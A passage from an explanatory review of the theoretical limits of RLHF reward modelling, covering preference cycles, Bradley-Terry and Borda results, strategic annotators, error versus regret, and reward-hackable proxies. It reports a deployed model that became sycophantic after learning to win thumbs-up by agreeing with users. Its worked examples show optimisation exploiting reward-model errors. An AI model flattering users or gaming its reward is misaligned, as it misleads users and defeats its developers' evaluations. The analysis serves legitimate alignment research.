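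This wasn't a failed attempt to remove a bias, so it isn't substitution in Lamparth and colleagues' sense. The explanation is also an early assessment, and OpenAI doesn't report testing it with a training run that left out the new signal. But the case shows that testing the optimised policy isn't enough if nobody measures the feature that shifts. OpenAI's offline evaluations of the finished model generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the model.

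The user trial was a particularly weak check because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback the update had started to reward. A policy that had learned to win approval by agreeing with people would probably do well on it. After the rollback, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process and would block launches over behavioural problems even when user trials looked good.

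## What proofs can show about the limits of reward modelling

Unlike an experiment, a proof can cover reward models that nobody has built, provided they meet its premises. So when a theorem seems to show that a flaw is fundamental, it helps to ask which approaches avoid its premises and whether anyone has checked those premises against real preferences.

### Preferences that form a cycle

The clearest limit is the cycle described earlier, which single scores can't represent. Three annotators can produce one just by ranking three responses to the same prompt:

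| Annotator | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Each of the three annotators has consistent preferences, but their majority preferences form what voting theorists call a Condorcet cycle. Two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response wins two thirds of comparisons when its score is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, higher. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, point out that the three gaps would then have to add up to $3 \ln 2 \approx 2.08$. But for any scores whatsoever,

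$$(r_A - r_B) + (r_B - r_C) + (r_C - r_A) = 0$$

The reward model minimises its average loss by giving all three responses the same score, which predicts a 50% chance of either response winning each comparison. The average loss is then 0.693, compared with 0.637 for a model that predicts each probability correctly. If the reward model has to rank the responses, the best ranking matches 56% of individual choices, compared with 67% for a model that can represent the cycle.

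Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that cycles are the only obstacle of this kind. If there are no ties and no cycles, responses can be scored so that the majority's choice scores higher in every pair. The scores only have to get the direction of each preference right, so the impossibility result covers any method that gives each response one number, including implicit reward models, whether or not it uses the Bradley-Terry loss.

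A larger network doesn't help. If a reward model's hidden representation can't distinguish A from C, the model has to score them equally, although C wins two thirds of the time. A richer representation separates them, but no set of scores can match all the preferences in the cycle. Dong and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, and in their experiments the loss was often lowest with a representation of intermediate size. But a model with a richer representation can still produce the same scores as one with a coarser representation, so the best achievable loss can't rise. The pattern probably reflects how they fitted the rewards.

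### How likely cycles are

Liu and colleagues also prove that a cycle becomes nearly certain as the number of responses grows, if at least three annotators rank them at random. When three annotators each rank three responses, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings produce a cycle, or one in 18. A set of 300 responses can be split into 100 separate groups of three. With random rankings, the groups are independent, so the chance that none contains a cycle is $(17/18)^{100}$, or about 0.3%.

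Real annotators don't rank responses at random, so Liu and colleagues extend the proof to annotators who tend to prefer some responses. Each response has a weight, and responses with larger weights tend to rank higher. The proof requires the weights to stay within fixed limits. If they run from 1 to 10, for example, the worst response beats the best one 9% of the time. That may be realistic when annotators compare poems, but not when they compare a correct answer with gibberish.

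The theorem also shows only that a cycle exists, not how many there are or whether they matter. When three annotators rank at random, only about 6% of groups of three responses form a cycle. The best response may also be outside any cycle. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, three responses form a cycle but a fourth beats each of them. A reward model can score the fourth response highest, and best-of-N will then pick it.

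### Checking real preferences for cycles

Singh and Davidov (2026) report in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* that researchers seldom check whether the preferences they model can be ranked at all, and that violations of this assumption are common in real comparison data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes the pipeline behind three of the models in Fein and colleagues' survey, acknowledges that human preferences are "often intransitive and context-dependent". The pipeline corrects or gives less weight to labels that form cycles and conflict with a reward model aligned to human judgements. This may improve training, but it also removes some of the evidence about whether the preferences can be ranked.

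The usual statistical test assumes the preferences contain no cycle and looks for evidence of one. With little data, it will nearly always find none. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) reverses the test, much as an equivalence test does for a bias. The reversed test assumes that the preferences can't be ranked until the data show that they can.

Suppose A, B and C are responses to one prompt, and A beats B, B beats C, and A beats C, each in 60 of 100 comparisons. The data fit a ranking perfectly, but Toyoda's test statistic is 4.03, just short of the 4.23 needed at the 5% level. One more win for A over C would raise it to 4.88. So even in this simple case, the test needs about 300 judgements, far more than preference datasets normally contain for one prompt. Toyoda tried the method only on simulated data.

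Passing the test wouldn't fully justify the Bradley-Terry model either. If A beats B two thirds of the time and B beats C two thirds of the time, the model requires A to beat C exactly 80% of the time, but a ranking requires only that A beat C at least half the time.

There is more evidence about language models used as judges. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found that their verdicts on long answers formed cycles 4.7% of the time for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026), four judges compared eight summaries of each of 30 documents, and their verdicts contained at least one cycle for 33% to 50% of documents, depending on the judge.

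These cycles are weak evidence about people. In the summary data, people rated each summary from 1 to 5, and such ratings can't form a cycle, so the judges' cycles there are more likely to be mistakes. Earlier studies that *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) reviews also found more cycles in weaker judges, which fits this explanation.

### Models that compare pairs directly

A model that reads two responses together escapes the theorem about cycles, because it doesn't have to give either one a score. Even two numbers per response are enough to represent the cycle above. Place A, B and C at equal distances around a circle, as points $(a, b)$, and define the advantage of response 1 over response 2 as

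$$a_1 b_2 - b_1 a_2$$

If the circle has a radius of 0.894, each response has an advantage of 0.69 over the next one, and $\sigma(0.69)$ is two thirds, as required.

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) tested a model of this general kind on cyclic data made from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates responses on several criteria. It created each cycle by switching criteria between pairs. For example, A might beat B on honesty, B beat C on helpfulness, and C beat A on honesty. Such data can show that a model represents cycles, but not that annotators produce them.

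Developers also need another way to train a policy, since there is no score to maximise. In Nash learning from human feedback, each of two policies tries to produce responses that people would prefer to the other's. The solution for the three-way cycle is to give each response a third of the time. Liu and colleagues prove that, if there is no KL penalty and there are no ties, the solution is a single response if and only if that response beats every other. Ordinary RLHF would tend to settle on one response even when the group is split.

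Comparing pairs also has drawbacks. Ranking 16 responses takes 120 comparisons instead of 16 scores, filtering data across prompts becomes harder, and the model can develop a position bias. But a pairwise model learns from the same human comparisons as a model that scores each response, so cycles aren't a fundamental problem for learning from comparisons.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

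Adding a constant to every Bradley-Terry score changes no predictions, as *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) notes for its own rankings. For reward models, the constant can differ between prompts, a kind of ambiguity that Skalse and colleagues analysed in 2023. If $c(x)$ is any function of the prompt, these two rewards fit the comparisons equally well:

$$r(x,y) \qquad \text{and} \qquad r(x,y) + c(x)$$

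A reward difference $c(x)$ that depends only on the prompt doesn't matter for a policy that answers one prompt at a time. In the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, adding $c(x)$ to the reward multiplies the weight of every response to that prompt by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are normalized.

The shift does matter when a developer filters data across prompts. It can also matter in a conversation, because the policy influences what the user writes next. Suppose equally good answers score 5 after a cheerful message and 1 after a technical question. A policy trained to maximise total reward over the conversation could learn to steer users towards small talk, even though the reward model ranks the answers to each message correctly.

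Comparisons often leave more than a shift in the rewards undetermined. If annotators compare A only with B, and C only with D, their choices don't determine the difference in reward between A and C. The reward model's estimate of that difference then comes from patterns in other data or from its base model. Developers can reduce this ambiguity by collecting comparisons that link the two pairs, or by asking annotators for ratings on a common scale.

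A recent impossibility claim shows why a proof's premises matter. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) studies a reward model that adapts to a new person from a few of their choices, without retraining. The introduction calls this "fundamentally impossible" with choices alone, even for expressive networks with unlimited data. But the proof covers a simplified one-layer network that multiplies a summary of the person's choices by fixed weights.

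In a one-feature version, if a person's true score gap between two responses is $\theta$, the average of their choices (counted as +1 or −1) is $\tanh(\theta/2)$. This average is 0.46 for a person with a gap of 1 and 0.96 for a person with a gap of 4. A network that multiplies the average by 2.16 gets the first person's gap right but estimates the second person's as only 2.09. It predicts that the second person will choose the better response 89% of the time, when the true figure is 98%. Reversing the tanh function would recover both gaps exactly, so the choices contain enough information to estimate them. Sun and colleagues solve the problem by adding response times, since people tend to choose faster when their preference is strong, but a more flexible network might also work.

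### When annotators disagree

Preferences can cause problems for a reward model even when they don't form a cycle. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this for "hidden context", their term for anything that affects annotators' choices but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who is choosing. When there is hidden context, a model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how many comparisons it wins.

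The argument is short. Let $p_{ij}$ be the share of people who prefer response $i$ to response $j$. When the loss is at its minimum, each response's predicted wins equal its actual wins:

$$\sum_{j} \sigma(r_i - r_j) = \sum_{j} p_{ij}$$

The left side rises with $r_i$, so a response with more wins must have a higher score. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates the result with five people and three colours. Two people prefer red to green to blue, and the other three prefer blue to red to green.

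| | Wins against red | Wins against green | Wins against blue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Blue | 3 | 3 | – | 6 |
| Green | 0 | – | 2 | 2 |

Three of the five people prefer blue to each of the other colours, but red wins the most pairwise comparisons. Fitting Bradley-Terry scores gives about 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green. The reward model therefore predicts that 58% of people prefer red to blue, although 60% prefer blue. If we leave green out of the data, blue comes first. So the winner can depend on which other responses the developer collected.

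The majority preferences here don't form a cycle, so a score could rank blue first and agree with every majority. Training with the standard loss doesn't produce that score. Dong and colleagues cite a reweighted loss that does follow majorities, so developers can avoid this problem while still using one score per response. Following the majority isn't always better, though, because red is everyone's first or second choice, while two people rank blue last.

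The pooled ranking can also differ from the ranking by average score. Suppose 60% of annotators score response A 3 points above B, and the other 40% score B 10 points above A. The first group chooses A 95% of the time, and the second almost never does. A wins 57% of comparisons overall and gets the higher reward, although B is ahead by an average of 2.2 points. This average assumes that one person's points are worth the same as another's. Once someone's preference is strong, making it stronger barely changes how often they choose that response, so comparisons understate strong preferences.

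The Borda result requires annotators to compare every pair equally often. It also requires an unrestricted reward function, as *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes. Real datasets meet neither condition exactly, since most contain only a few responses to each prompt. Dong and colleagues also cite a proof that RLHF does follow majorities when a single person labels each comparison. The "majority" is then that one person's choice, so the data omit disagreement that still exists in the population.

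### When annotators misreport

Other results cover annotators who lie about their preferences to influence the policy. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two annotators and two features. Suppose the features are accuracy and warmth, and the first annotator cares only about accuracy and the second only about warmth.

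| Response | Accuracy | Warmth | Total if both are honest | Total if the first pretends to dislike warmth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Lying gets the first annotator response B, which raises their reward from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers the second annotator's from 0.5 to zero.

A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with $k$ annotators, any strategyproof method loses at least $(k-1)/k$ of average reward in the worst case, compared with the best policy. With ten annotators, that is a loss of at least 0.9 when the best policy achieves about 1. Their proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which shows that a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two options.

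For example, suppose each of ten annotators has a favourite response worth 1 to them and 0 to everyone else, while a compromise is worth 0.99 to everyone. Following any one annotator produces an average reward of 0.1 instead of 0.99. Choosing the annotator at random, the main mechanism in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), does no better here. A method restricted to two options could do worse, because both might be worthless to everyone.

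This is a worst-case result, and the proof allows any combination of preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues partly avoid the worst case with a method that estimates how much each annotator values each feature, then takes the median, which an extreme report can't move far. The incentive to lie shrinks as each annotator supplies more comparisons, and if the number of annotators also grows, the policy approaches the best one.

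The escape works only if the policy can adjust each feature independently. It can't in the example above, because the warmer response is also the less accurate one. The analysis also assumes that rewards are linear in known features, and it doesn't show whether annotators misreport in practice. Someone paid to compare responses may not care how the policy turns out, while users who rate a chatbot they rely on have more reason to care.

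### Low error and a bad policy

A reward model can be almost perfect on its training distribution and still produce a bad policy. Fluri and colleagues formalised this in 2024 by comparing a reward model's average error with the policy's regret, the gap between its true reward and the best possible. They proved that a small enough error guarantees low regret for a given data distribution, but that for any fixed level of error, however low, some distributions allow high regret.

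Suppose one in a million of the starting policy's responses is of a strange type. These responses have a true reward of −1, but the reward model gives them a score of 1.5. All other responses have a true reward of 0, and the reward model scores them correctly. Its average error is 0.0000025. A dataset of 100,000 preference pairs would probably contain no responses of the strange type, so nothing in the data would correct the mistake.

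With $\beta = 0.1$, optimisation multiplies the odds of the strange type by $e^{1.5/0.1}$, or about 3.3 million. The strange type goes from one response in a million to 77% of the policy's output, and the average true reward falls from 0 to −0.77. A stronger penalty of $\beta = 0.2$ would keep the strange type to about 0.2% of responses, but a rarer type with a higher score could still become common.

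The guarantee is weak because any single response from a language model can be very unlikely. If every response has a probability of at least $p$, an average error of $\varepsilon$ means that no single error can exceed $\varepsilon / p$. This limit is useful when there are only ten possible responses. But if a response has 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half, the whole response has a probability of about $10^{-30}$, and the limit on its error is about $10^{30}\varepsilon$, which is too large to be useful.

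The 2022 theorems on hackable proxies, also by Skalse and colleagues, have a different premise. They call a reward hackable if some change of policy raises it while lowering the true reward. Consider three responses that the learned reward ranks correctly:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Learned reward | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

A policy that gives A 60% of the time and C 40% of the time averages 1.2 on both rewards. Switching to B every time raises the learned reward to 1.5 but lowers the true reward to 1. The learned reward is therefore hackable, even though it ranks A, B and C correctly.

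In general, a policy's average reward is a weighted sum, with the policy's probabilities as the weights. If the policy can mix responses freely, then for any two rewards, some change to the policy will raise one average and lower the other, unless one reward is constant or is a rescaled and shifted copy of the other. But if the policy had to give the same response every time, whether A, B or C, the learned reward in the example could not be hacked.

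By this definition, almost every learned reward is hackable, which supports Casper and colleagues' classification of reward hacking as "fundamental". But the definition requires only that a harmful change exist, not that optimisation would produce it. In the example, full optimisation without a penalty would lead to A, the best response by either measure.

### A proof that training can generalise

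By contrast, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, prove a bound on how far a policy falls short of the best one. The bound shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of training prompts, so quadrupling the prompts roughly halves it.

The main premise is that the training data cover the relevant features. A response is represented by a list of features, and any response the policy might produce must be almost entirely a combination of features that appeared in training. The remainder must shrink at least as fast as $1/n$. This premise excludes the strange response in the earlier example if what makes it strange never appears in the training data, so the result doesn't conflict with that of Fluri and colleagues.

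Li and colleagues also assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that training uses the true reward. Their analysis includes no reward model learned from comparisons, so the proof can't show that such a model would avoid errors. They confirmed the predicted rate in simulations, but that doesn't establish whether the features of real language models meet the coverage condition. For ordinary stochastic training, the proof uses $n^4$ updates to match the $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate, which is a trillion updates for 1,000 prompts.

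### Which measured flaws the theorems predict

A theorem can't predict a measured flaw if it only proves that some error is possible. The table compares flaws researchers have found in real models with the closest theorem to each.

| Measured flaw | Closest theorem | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward models misrank paraphrases | Razin and colleagues' result on scores from log-probabilities | No better than chance on unseen one-word responses, if hidden representations stay fixed |
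| Reward models agree with users' wrong answers | Shapira and colleagues' result on annotators' preferences | A higher average reward for agreement if annotators favour it by their measure |
| The same content scores higher in some languages | Shifts between prompts | Such gaps can exist, but not which languages gain |
| Reward models keep values from their base model | Gaps that comparisons leave undetermined | The base model can matter, but not which values it contributes |
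| Quality falls as optimisation continues | Error and regret | A fall is possible, but not when it starts or which feature causes it |
| Length, hedging, answer position and the style of particular models affect the score | None of those above | Nothing specific |

Only the first two entries predict a particular failure, and both rely on detailed premises about how the model computes its score or what annotators prefer. The broader theorems cover more models but establish less about each. The same is true of Lamparth and colleagues' theorem on audit scores, which shows that a repair can shift the problem to another bias but doesn't identify that bias.

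Among the five single-score reward models that Fein and colleagues tested, some were biased toward longer responses and others toward shorter ones. A theorem that assumes only a single score therefore could not predict the direction of the bias. To predict it, a proof would need another premise, such as how often annotators chose the longer of two equally good responses, which researchers could check in the training data.
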